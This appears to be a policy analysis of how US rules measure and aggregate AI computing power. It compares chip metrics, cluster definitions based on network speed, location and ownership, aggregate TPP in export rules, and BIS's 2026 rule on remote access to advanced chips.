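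Experience since 2022 supports using more than one limit. Limits based on speed and interconnect allowed China to get the H800, which was nearly as good as an H100 for training. China could still get the H20 under limits based on speed and density, and that chip was better than an H100 for some kinds of inference (running a finished model). A limit on TPP alone would have stopped the H800 but let through an H20 with a smaller, cheaper die.

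Every extra limit also adds work and uncertainty for companies, most of which have nothing to do with AI clusters. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that small firms would "over-comply" and hold back legitimate exports because they could not tell what the rule covered. Another argued that simpler controls would serve BIS's aims better. In its December 2024 rule, BIS conceded that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

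Of the three kinds of limit, memory bandwidth is the easiest to apply, because makers advertise it and there is little dispute about what it means. For interconnect bandwidth, the exporter must decide which connections to include, and one commenter in 2022 asked BIS how to add them up. To calculate performance density, an outsider needs the area of every logic die and the process used to make it, but datasheets often omit these details.

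Memory bandwidth is therefore probably the best metric to add to TPP in a rule for single chips. It covers the main use for which TPP is a poor guide, and the numbers are public. Performance density is worth the extra complexity if the drafter mainly fears that buyers will combine many small chips. The case for an interconnect limit on each chip is weaker because the A800 and H800 lost little value when NVIDIA slowed their links, though a much lower limit might have done more.

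A memory limit may also need less frequent revision than a limit on arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis says memory speed has improved slowly compared with logic chips, and most of the recent gains have come from costly packaging. But memory is still getting faster, and Micron says its HBM4 has more than twice the bandwidth of the previous generation at the same capacity. Two of these stacks deliver about 5,600 GB/s, and a third would take a chip past the 6,500 GB/s limit unless the designer ran them below full speed. A chip with only two stacks would have 72 GB of memory, less than an H100 from 2022.

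## Adding up a cluster: legal wordings and units

A cluster's theoretical speed is the sum of its chips' speeds, but an AI chip has a different speed for each number format. Anyone who sets a limit for clusters therefore has to specify which speeds to add, or choose another unit. In 2023 and 2024, American officials and legislators wrote three definitions of a large cluster, each with a limit of 10^20 operations per second. None specifies a number format, so two people could apply the same definition to the same site and disagree about whether the site exceeds the limit.

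### Three versions of one limit

The executive order of October 2023 instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. The reports had to include the cluster's location and total computing power. Chaudhry (2024) quotes the order's definition in full in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

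California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, contained a similar definition. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill would have required companies that operated such clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train one of those models. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

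The third definition appeared in the Federal Register in September 2024, when BIS proposed a regulation to carry out the order's reporting duties. The capacity clauses compare as follows:

| | 2023 order | SB 1047 | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^20 | at least 10^20 | more than 10^20 |
| Type of operation | integer or floating-point | integer or floating-point | "e.g., integer or floating-point" |
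| Link to AI training | speed "for training AI" | cluster "can be used for training" AI | speed "for AI training" |
| Sparse speeds | no mention | no mention | excluded |
| Multiply-accumulate | no mention | no mention | two operations |

Each definition also sets a minimum network speed, and the order's covers only machines in a single data center.

All three definitions use the phrase "theoretical maximum", which means peak speed, so a cluster's rating does not depend on how well the owner uses the chips or whether the site has enough electricity to run them all at once. The definitions do not specify whether to count chips that are in storage or awaiting repair. BIS's 2006 guide for computers left out spare processors that users could not access, and a cluster rule could do the same.

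The definitions apply to "machines", which contain ordinary processors and general-purpose circuits as well as tensor cores. Read literally, they might require an owner to add up the speeds of all these parts. The general-purpose circuits on an H100 perform 32-bit arithmetic at about 7% of the chip's dense 16-bit speed, so including them would matter only for a cluster just below the limit.

"Integer or floating-point" presumably means that the owner uses whichever speed is higher, since adding the two would count the same tensor cores twice. The 2024 proposal introduces the two types with "e.g.", so other operations might count too. Commenters had criticised BIS for similar vagueness in its first rule on AI chips, which included bitwise operations.

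In SB 1047, the reference to training describes the cluster. Any cluster that can train AI meets that condition, but the bill doesn't tie the speed to training, so an owner would probably have had to calculate speed in the fastest format, even one that is useful only for running finished models. In the order and the proposal, the reference to training follows the speed, so it more naturally limits which formats count.

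The choice of number format could make a large difference for older chips. An A100 performs 1,248 trillion operations per second on 4-bit integers, which developers rarely use for training, and 312 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers. A cluster would need about 80,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at the 4-bit speed, but about 320,000 at the 16-bit speed.

BIS's other two additions each remove a possible factor-of-two difference in the cluster's rating. Under the order, an owner could have halved the rating by counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation or, in most cases, doubled it by using sparse speeds. The fastest version of the B300 has a sparse 4-bit speed of 20,000 trillion operations per second, so 5,000 of them come to exactly 10^20. If sparse speeds counted, they would meet SB 1047's limit of "at least" 10^20 but not the proposal's limit of "more than"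 10^20.

### One site, several totals

Take a site with 20,000 H100s and 5,000 B300s, all on a network fast enough to count. Its dense speed depends on the format:

16 bits: 20,000 × 989.4 trillion + 5,000 × 2,500 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10^19

8 bits: 20,000 × 1,979 trillion + 5,000 × 5,000 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10^19

each chip's fastest format: 20,000 × 1,979 trillion + 5,000 × 15,000 trillion ≈ 1.15 × 10^20

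Only the last total is above 10^20. It adds 8-bit operations on the H100s to 4-bit operations on the B300s, because the H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode. The owner could argue that a cluster's maximum should be the speed at which all its chips can do the same kind of arithmetic, which would be the 8-bit figure. A regulator could respond that the cluster's maximum is the sum of its chips' maximums. The wording of the 2024 proposal allows either reading.

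The owner could also argue that 4-bit arithmetic is not "for AI training". This argument would have been strong in September 2024, when BIS published the proposal, but it became much weaker once developers could train models mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. A site like this one could therefore have become reportable without any change to its hardware.

The order's definition allows an even wider range of results. If the owner counts each multiply-accumulate once and uses 16-bit arithmetic, the site comes to 1.6 × 10^19. With sparse speeds in the fastest formats, it comes to 1.8 × 10^20, eleven times as much. The 8-bit total with sparsity is about 1.3 × 10^20, which also exceeds the limit. BIS's two additions narrow the range to a factor of about three and a half, nearly all of it due to the choice of number format.

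### Comments on the proposal

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. Two trade associations wanted more consistent measurement. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, asked BIS for guidance on measuring and reporting compute. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, argued that compute thresholds can work only if developers measure compute in roughly the same way. Both recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

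Those principles concern training compute, so they would have helped a developer decide whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations. A cluster's owner would still have had to choose a number format, and the two associations did not ask BIS to specify one.

CCIA found another gap. An owner had to notify BIS upon "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, but it was unclear what the owner had to do in later quarters if the cluster just stayed in operation. CCIA suggested a short confirmation instead of a new detailed report. SIIA also asked whether clusters in continuous use would need ongoing reports.

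BIS also wanted notice of plans for the next six months, so owners would have had to count chips that had not yet arrived. If the owner of the example site planned to add 8,000 B300s, the site's planned 8-bit speed would rise to about 1.05 × 10^20, and the owner would have to report before the site reached the limit in any common format.

Other commenters wanted more data about each cluster. MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that BIS had listed four topics for its follow-up questions and that none of them explicitly covered clusters. It proposed a fifth topic, for the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. Owners would report:

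- the types and quantities of chips, and the specifications of the links between them
- total computing capacity and planned expansions
- total power use, and long-term agreements with electricity suppliers
- the proportions of work devoted to training, to running models and to tasks other than AI

Chaudhry proposed a national registry of large groups of advanced chips. Data centers would have reported the models and numbers of their chips and their total computing power, and updated the entries regularly. But the registry would have used the order's definition of a cluster, which lacks BIS's clarifications about sparsity and multiply-accumulates.

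An inventory of chips would have solved much of the measurement problem. An official with a list of 20,000 H100s and 5,000 B300s can calculate the site's speed in any number format, and recalculate it if the government changes the definition. A single reported figure, such as 6.5 × 10^19, doesn't show what the owner counted.

BIS never finalised the proposal, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as proposed but not enacted. The proposal was meant to implement the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS had estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

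### Choosing a unit

A drafter could avoid the ambiguity by naming a format, or by measuring clusters in something other than operations per second. The choice affects how much a new chip counts relative to an old one. In the example site, the B300s make up anywhere from a fifth to about two thirds of the total:

| Unit | 20,000 H100s | 5,000 B300s | Whole site | B300s' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
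| op/s at 16 bits | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.25 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 39% |
| op/s at 8 bits | 4.0 × 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 6.5 × 10^19 | 39% |
| op/s at each chip's fastest format | 4.0 × 10^19 | 7.5 × 10^19 | 1.15 × 10^20 | 65% |
| Aggregate TPP | 316 million | 300 million | 616 million | 49% |
| H100-equivalents at 16 bits | 20,000 | 12,600 | 32,600 | 39% |
| H100-equivalents by TPP | 20,000 | 19,000 | 39,000 | 49% |
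| Number of chips | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 20% |
| Maximum power of the chips | 14 MW | 7 MW | 21 MW | 33% |

Counting operations in whatever format is fastest keeps the rule simple. The owner takes the highest dense speed from each datasheet. The regulator doesn't need a list of approved formats or a conversion formula, and new formats count as soon as chips support them.

The drawback is that an operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. Each time chipmakers introduce a shorter format, fewer chips are enough to reach the limit. These are the numbers of chips that reach 10^20 operations per second:

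| Chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At the fastest dense format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | 50,500 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, but the number of chips needed to reach the limit, counting each chip's fastest format, fell by a factor of nearly 18. A limit that applied only to the largest clusters of 2023 would by late 2026 apply to a cluster of about 40 racks, each with 72 Rubin chips. Some tightening may be desirable, but here it would result from chipmakers' design decisions, not the regulator's.

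A fixed number format removes most of that variation. If the rule specified dense 16-bit floating-point operations, the example site would have one rating. The owner could calculate it from published figures and use it to estimate training time. At 25% utilisation, the site would need about 143 days to perform 10^26 operations.

A fixed format can miss real improvements, though, such as most of Rubin's gain in 8-bit speed, and designers can drop the format from their chips. Such redesigns are probably a smaller risk for a reporting rule than for an export control, because most data-center owners buy chips for their usefulness and don't design them around a reporting threshold. However, a few large data-center owners also design chips, and the regulator would need to be able to change the format.

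Aggregate TPP is a compromise between the two approaches, because it counts every format but weights it by bit length. It also saves work. Makers and exporters already have to know each chip's TPP, and BIS has already decided how to handle sparsity and multiply-accumulates. The owner only has to multiply each rating by the number of chips and add the results:

20,000 × 15,824 + 5,000 × 60,000 ≈ 616 million

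A disadvantage is that TPP has no direct physical meaning. Dividing the site's total by 16 gives 3.9 × 10^19, about a fifth more than its actual 16-bit speed, because the B300's rating comes from its 4-bit mode. The total also depends on the version of each chip. With the slower B300s in NVIDIA's DGX servers, each rated at a TPP of 54,000, the same site would total about 586 million.

H100-equivalents are easier to picture and convenient for comparing sites with different chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. But a count of H100-equivalents is incomplete unless it is given with the number format used to compare the chips. One B300 equals 2.5 H100s by 16-bit speed, 3.8 by TPP and 7.6 by speed in each chip's fastest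 format.

The H100 itself also comes in several versions. The plug-in card has 76% of the 16-bit speed of the most powerful version, so using the card as the baseline would raise the example site's count from about 32,600 to about 43,000 H100-equivalents. A law could avoid this ambiguity by defining an H100-equivalent as a fixed amount, such as 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, but the threshold would then be equivalent to an ordinary speed limit. The more memorable name may still be useful in a public report, but it adds little to a legal definition and will become less helpful as people forget the chip.

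A chip count is the easiest figure to check on site, since an inspector can compare the chips in the racks with purchase records. But the chips differ too much for the count to measure capacity, which was also the weakness of the old proposal to regulate computers by their number of processors. The 5,000 B300s are a fifth of the chips at the example site but supply nearly half of its TPP. An owner could replace H100s with B300s one for one and almost quadruple the TPP of those chips without changing the count. Chip counts are therefore useful as part of a report but make a poor limit, unless the rule applies to a single product.

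Power is an attractive unit because a large site needs a grid connection, which outsiders can learn about without the owner's help. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the fastest B300 at up to 1,400, so the chips at the example site could draw 21 megawatts, not counting servers, networking and cooling. But that much power could supply either 30,000 H100s with a combined TPP of 475 million or 15,000 B300s with a combined TPP of 900 million. A limit in megawatts would therefore allow more computing power with each generation of chips. It would also cover data centers that do little AI work, such as those that store files or host websites.

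Some proposals would add a second quantity. Rahman recommends registration for clusters that exceed either a limit on speed or a limit on the memory attached to their AI chips. Memory capacity is easy to find on a datasheet, but a regulator would have to justify and update two limits, and the owners of some machines with modest speed would have to report them.

Aggregate TPP is probably the best choice for a rule tied to export controls because the chips already have official ratings. A government that mainly wants to estimate what a site could train would learn more from dense 16-bit and 8-bit speeds. Either limit would work better with the kind of inventory that MIRI and Chaudhry proposed, since officials could then convert old reports when the unit changed.

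### Aggregate TPP in export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the most extensive use of aggregate TPP in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Until then, BIS had mainly restricted exports of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, where it considered even small numbers dangerous. For most of the world, it was worried about quantities large enough to train the most advanced models, so it needed a way to add up shipments of different chips. The rule required exporters to add the TPP of every chip in an order, and it set limits for countries, companies and individual buyers.

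| Limit or reporting level | Aggregate TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception: exporter notifies BIS of a shipment | more than 3.2 million | 200 |
| Small-order exception: yearly maximum per buyer | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Allied buyer's certification goes to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 |
| Country's maximum, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Approved company's maximum in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
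| Approved company's maximum in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Most of the TPP figures correspond to round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose the quantities in H100s and multiplied them by the H100's TPP of about 15,825. Writing the rule in TPP let BIS apply the same limits to other chips without naming an NVIDIA product. The country cap, for example, was equivalent to about 13,200 B300s. It was also equivalent to 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is almost the same as the executive order's limit for a single cluster, although the cap applied to a whole country.

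The country cap applied to places that were neither close partners of the United States nor under an arms embargo. BIS would presumptively approve licences until a country reached 790 million TPP, and then refuse further ones. A government that gave security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100%. The example site alone would have used 78% of an ordinary cap.

The rule was not entirely clear about how to calculate a country's total. In one passage, BIS described the cap as a cumulative installed base for the whole period up to the end of 2027. In another, it planned to add up the TPP it had licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". Under the first method, a country that received 790 million TPP in 2025 could get no more until 2028. Under the second, its total might have reset each January. BIS more likely intended the first, because it stated the period explicitly and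 set no yearly cap.

An installed base also changes after the chips arrive. BIS stopped counting chips that failed or that owners lost, damaged, moved elsewhere or resold. This makes sense if the aim is to limit a country's computing power at any one time, but it requires ongoing records. A regulator that limits only new shipments can work from sales documents.

The small-order exception let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP in each calendar year without the exporter needing a licence. All exporters' shipments to the same owner counted towards the limit, so a buyer could not obtain more by dividing an order among several suppliers. Before each shipment, the buyer had to certify that it would not take them over the limit, and the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS. Distributors could not use the exception.

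These orders apparently did not count towards a country's cap, because BIS planned to add up only licensed chips. Thirty buyers using the full exception could have received 807 million TPP in one year, more than the cap allowed under licences. BIS considered the amount each buyer could receive too small for training the most advanced models, which is reasonable if each buyer operates alone.

The totals also left out many chips, because BIS counted only products in the upper band of the chip controls, 3A090.a and its related entries. An H20 has a TPP of 2,368 but was below that band, so a country could have imported 100,000 of them, with a combined TPP of about 237 million, without using any of its cap. This is a serious omission for a measure of total computing power. BIS seems to have recognised this elsewhere in the rule. When an exporter used the Notified Advanced Computing exception to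 send chips to a cluster, BIS wanted to know the combined TPP of every chip the finished cluster would contain.

BIS set percentage limits for companies that it approved to build data centers worldwide. Each could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and 18 close partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. An American company with a total of 10 billion TPP could therefore have installed up to 700 million TPP in one country outside the group.

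Percentage limits don't become outdated as chips improve, but they set no absolute ceiling. If the company doubled its total, it could double the amount in that country too. To check a single installation, BIS also needed to know about all the chips owned by the company, its parent and its subsidiaries.

None of these limits took effect in practice. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the head of BIS told staff not to enforce the rule, Reed Smith reported. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 but kept its unit, aggregate TPP. The remote-access rule of the same month has a limit of 12 million aggregate TPP.

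BIS had also used aggregate TPP in January 2026, when it eased licence reviews for certain chips going to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an applicant must show that the exports' aggregate TPP will not exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

If the comparison covers one product at a time, the unit makes no difference because the chip's TPP cancels out. A company that has shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers can export 50,000 either way. The unit matters a great deal if the comparison covers the company's whole range. A company that has shipped 100,000 B300s to American customers has shipped 6 billion TPP, and half of that would allow it to export about 190,000 H200s, nearly twice the number of chips it shipped to Americans. The one-product reading seems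 more likely, because applicants must also report how many units of the product in the application they have shipped for use in the United States.

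## Deciding which machines count as one cluster

A rule must define where a cluster ends before anyone can add up its chips. The 2006 formula for computers did not add together machines that share an Ethernet or InfiniBand network. Most AI clusters use one or the other, so a hall with 10,000 AI chips would be rated no higher than its fastest server. Since 2022, US officials have tried defining a cluster by a volume of space, a data center, a fast network, an owner and, most recently, the customers who use the machines.

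### Physical volume

The controls BIS issued in October 2022 define a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion floating-point operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. According to a note to the definition, that volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor, which is enough for 400 racks, each 4 by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high. An exporter who knows that certain items are for such a machine in China needs a licence, even if the chips are too weak to fall under entry 3A090.

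An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second at either bit length, so about 1,500 of them reach the 64-bit limit. At 32 chips to a rack, they fill 47 racks, which occupy far less than the permitted volume.

An owner might try to stay below the limit by spreading the racks out. Keeping fewer than 47 of them in any 6,400 square feet would take about eight and a half times the floor space of a tightly packed hall. The cables would be longer, but light crosses a metre of glass fibre in about 5 nanoseconds, so an extra 200 metres would add only a microsecond of delay, and the machine would run at nearly the same speed.

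Whether this would succeed depends on how an official draws the envelope, because the definition fixes its volume but not its shape. If the official can draw it tightly around the racks and leave out the empty floor, spreading the racks out doesn't help the owner. But then the volume limit hardly limits anything, because 400 racks scattered across a large campus would fit inside it.

The definition also has no minimum network speed. A note describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of closely coupled cores, but an official would have to judge how closely coupled they must be. If three companies each rent space for 600 H100s in the same hall, the hall's combined capacity exceeds 100 petaflops, but no single company's machines do.

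The definition's bit lengths suit scientific computing better than AI. NVIDIA cut the B300's 64-bit speed so sharply that reaching the 64-bit limit would take well over 70,000 of the chips. The definition still works for the B300 only because BIS also included a 32-bit limit, which about 2,600 of them reach.

### One data center

The executive order of October 2023 counted only machines in a single data center. This boundary is easy to inspect because an official can visit the building, and the owner already has its address, floor plan and electricity bill.

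The order didn't define a data center, however, and the largest AI sites are campuses. Crusoe, the company developing OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned eight buildings there. Suppose a smaller campus has two buildings 500 metres apart, each with a capacity of 6 × 10^19 operations per second. Neither building reaches the order's limit of 10^20 if each counts as a separate data center, but if the campus counts as one, the same hardware totals 1.2 × 10^20 and the owner has to report it.

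A drafter could define a site as all the buildings within one fence or on one grid connection. That would settle how to count most campuses, but it would leave out machines in another town that work on the same task.

### Network speed

The machines had to be in one data center and "transitively connected" by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). California's SB 1047 used the same speed, and BIS's 2024 reporting proposal raised it to 300 Gbit/s, but neither required the machines to be in one place.

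"Transitively" means that two machines belong together if a chain of fast enough links joins them, even if they have no direct link. To apply the test, one can draw the network and erase every link at or below the minimum speed. Each group of machines still joined is one cluster.

Take five halls in the same data center, called A to E, each with a capacity of 3 × 10^19 operations per second:

| Link | Speed, Gbit/s | Over 100? | Over 300? |
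|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 400 | yes | yes |
| B to C | 400 | yes | yes |
| C to D | 200 | yes | no |
| D to E | 400 | yes | yes |

With a minimum of 100 Gbit/s, all five halls form one cluster with a total of 1.5 × 10^20, which is above the reporting limit. A and E count together even though data between them passes through the other three halls. With a minimum of 300 Gbit/s, the link from C to D no longer qualifies. A, B and C then form a cluster of 9 × 10^19, D and E form one of 6 × 10^19, and the owner has nothing to report.

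The transitive rule stops an owner from breaking up a cluster on paper by removing direct links between some of the machines. But it also means that a single 400 Gbit/s cable between two halls of 50,000 chips each makes them one cluster, though the cable provides only 8 megabits per second for each chip in a hall. An H100 server normally has 400 Gbit/s per chip, which is 50,000 times as much.

It's also unclear whether the minimum speed applies to each network link or to a machine's total bandwidth. Amazon's rental servers with eight H100s connect to the network through 32 cards of 100 Gbit/s each, for a total of 3,200 Gbit/s. That total is far above either limit, but no single card is "over" 100. If the minimum applied to each link, a huge cluster of these servers would have been outside all three definitions. An official would surely add up the parallel links, and a drafter could make this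 explicit by setting the minimum for each machine's total bandwidth.

### From 100 to 300 Gbit/s

The order allowed the Commerce Department to revise its technical conditions, so BIS could change the minimum. Network equipment mostly comes in standard speeds of 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s, so for a single link, raising the minimum from 100 to 300 Gbit/s in practice excluded 200 Gbit/s. Each network card in NVIDIA's A100 servers usually ran at that speed, while those in its H100 servers run at 400 Gbit/s. BIS probably wanted to exclude ordinary cloud networks, which were getting faster, and keep counting the ones that companies built for training on current chips.

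The change would have affected few sites, since it takes about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. It also had little room to work in, because newer networks are well above both limits. The next table gives NVIDIA's speeds per chip in one direction (NVIDIA usually advertises links inside a server or rack at twice these figures, because it adds up both directions):

| Chip | Inside a server or rack, Gbit/s | Between servers or racks, Gbit/s |
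|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,600 | 400 |
| B300 | 7,200 | 800 |
| Rubin | 14,400 | 1,600 |

Data travels between sites over optical fibre as separate colours of light. Each colour, or channel, commonly carries 400 or 800 Gbit/s, so a single long-distance channel can exceed the 300 Gbit/s minimum. A pair of fibres with 64 channels of 400 Gbit/s carries 25,600 Gbit/s in each direction. Divided among 50,000 chips, that is about 0.5 Gbit/s per chip, roughly 1/1,600 of what a B300 has between racks, but an owner with enough money can lay hundreds of fibres.

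A minimum speed for links thus no longer separates machines in one building from machines in different cities. Raising it further wouldn't help for long, because long-distance channels get faster too. A limit that compares the bandwidth between two groups of machines with their computing speed would track their real capacity more closely. Composite theoretical performance, the rating in force until 2006, did something like this by giving processors less credit if their links were slow. But an owner would need a map of the whole network to make this comparison, and the result would change whenever engineers rearranged the cables.

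### Training across several sites

Companies were already training large models in more than one data center when the order limited its definition to one. Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, published in December 2023, describes training the largest of them on chips in multiple data centers. According to the report, Google's network was fast enough for the sites to train the model in sync. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 also describes training across several data centers, using groups of 8,960 chips. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers at once.

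Cloud companies have begun to build data centers that are designed to work together. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that a dedicated network connected its new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,000 kilometres apart. A signal takes at least 5 milliseconds to cover that distance. Microsoft said the sites work together on a single job, whereas an ordinary data center runs many separate applications. Amazon says Project Rainier, the cluster it built for Anthropic, spans several data centers in the United States. In August 2025, NVIDIA introduced network equipment for linking distant sites.

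These accounts come from companies with an interest in making their networks sound impressive, and they rarely disclose how much of a training run each site handled. Google's reports also don't give the distances between its data centers, which could be neighbouring buildings. Still, Google and OpenAI were describing models they had already trained, so training at more than one site is an established practice.

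Under the order's definition, two linked sites capable of 8 × 10^19 operations per second each would both have been exempt, even if they trained one model together. SB 1047 and the 2024 proposal would have counted them as one cluster if the connection between them was fast enough. Researchers have made progress in training models over much slower connections, so any minimum network speed may leave out some machines that can work together.

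### Ownership

Ownership is easier to document than a network. The order required whoever acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 counted an approved company's chips together with those of its parent and subsidiaries. This prevents a company from avoiding a limit by splitting a cluster between subsidiaries.

BIS also looks at corporate parents when it licenses chip sales. Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 that a company headquartered in China, or with a parent headquartered there, needs a licence for advanced chips even if the company is located elsewhere. BIS said this clarified a requirement dating from November 2023.

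The owner of a building, the owner of the chips in it and the company that uses them can be three different businesses. If a rule applies to anyone who "possesses" a cluster, all three might have to report it, or each might assume that another will. Ownership is also a poor guide to what the machines can do together. One company may have chips on four continents with no fast links between them, and two companies could agree to connect neighbouring sites and train a model jointly.

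The greater problem for export controls was that Chinese companies didn't need to own chips. They could rent them in countries where the chips' owner was free to buy them. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014.

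### The customer served: the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely closed this route with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new boundary depends on where a data center's customers have their headquarters. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order required agencies to change the name.

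An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country in BIS's group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Indirect access also counts, so a data center can't avoid the rule by renting to an intermediary that rents to a Chinese company. BIS reviews applications case by case.

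The limit applies to a single data center or to a set of "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition depends on how the sites operate, not on the bandwidth between them.

A few hypothetical cases show how the tests combine. They cover only the limit on access, not the rule's separate licence requirement for five countries.

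| Access provided | Over the limit? |
|---|---|
| 5 million TPP to a Chinese company, at a site with a capacity of 500 million | no |
| 14 million to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | yes |
| 14 million to a company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore | no |
| 7 million and 6 million to a Chinese company, at two linked sites | yes |
| 7 million and 6 million to the same company, at two sites that are not linked | no |
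| 14 million to a Chinese retailer, for recommending products | exempt |

The first case is the main departure from the reporting rules of 2023 and 2024, because the size of the site no longer matters. A very large data center needs no licence under this test if it serves few customers from the listed places, while a site with only about a thousand H100s can exceed the limit if it rents them all to one Chinese company.

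The exemption in the last row covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the chips that rank products for a retailer can also train a language model, so the operator can't tell from capacity alone whether the exemption applies and has to know what the customer is running.

#### How the rule reaches a service

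The rule's licence requirement applies when somebody exports chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. Wiley therefore read the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without overturning it entirely. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of an article by that research firm, loosely describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. The rule probably doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, since moving or renting them there is not an export.

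The requirement also applies after chips are sold. If a data center bought them for permitted uses and later starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to the listed customers, the owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. According to Morrison Foerster, the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content doesn't apply, so a covered chip is still subject to the rule when it is built into a foreign-made server.

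The control covers the chips in entry 3A090, computers and boards in 4A090, and related software and technology. It leaves out separate high-bandwidth memory, which has its own controls.

Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have about a month to arrive under the old terms. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could contest BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments.

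Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says they must file monthly reports in return.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

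#### What to count

BIS says it aims to control computing power at a level that companies can use to train or run advanced models. This explains why the limit covers both uses, but it doesn't determine a particular number, because a company can run an advanced model on a single server, while training one takes thousands of chips.

Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up access as key issues for companies to raise in comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. One question is whether to count each customer separately, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country and in another to access for "companies". If a data center rents 4 million TPP to each of four unrelated Chinese companies, each is below the limit when counted separately, but the combined total is 16 million and the data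 center needs a licence. Using the combined total is safer for an operator, and it also prevents a customer from splitting a contract among affiliates.

Different customers can also rent the same chips at different times. If one Chinese company uses a group of chips by day and another uses them by night, an operator could count the chips once, or count them once for each customer and double the total. Counting them once fits the idea of theoretical capacity better, because a chip can't do two chips' work at once.

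Contracts for cloud computing often promise a share of a large pool rather than particular machines. An operator could count the chips the customer is using, the maximum the contract allows, or the whole pool the customer's work might run on. The contractual maximum seems the most sensible choice because both parties know it in advance, but it works only if the contract sets a maximum and the operator's software enforces it.

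### How wide should the boundary be?

The argument for a wide boundary is that counting two sites separately when they can train a model together understates what their owner or customer can do. Separate counting also encourages companies to build two medium-sized sites with a fast connection instead of one large site. Two sites would cost more and be harder to inspect, without reducing anyone's computing power.

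Operators need a boundary they can observe. An owner can count the chips in one building but may not know what a customer has connected to them from elsewhere. Cloud companies commonly balance work and copy data between sites so that a failure at one doesn't interrupt the service. The description of linked data centers could cover much of this practice, and a slow link might be enough, so a company with dozens of sites could find that they all legally count as one data center. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count their sites together, and to consider using separate equipment to serve customers from the listed places.

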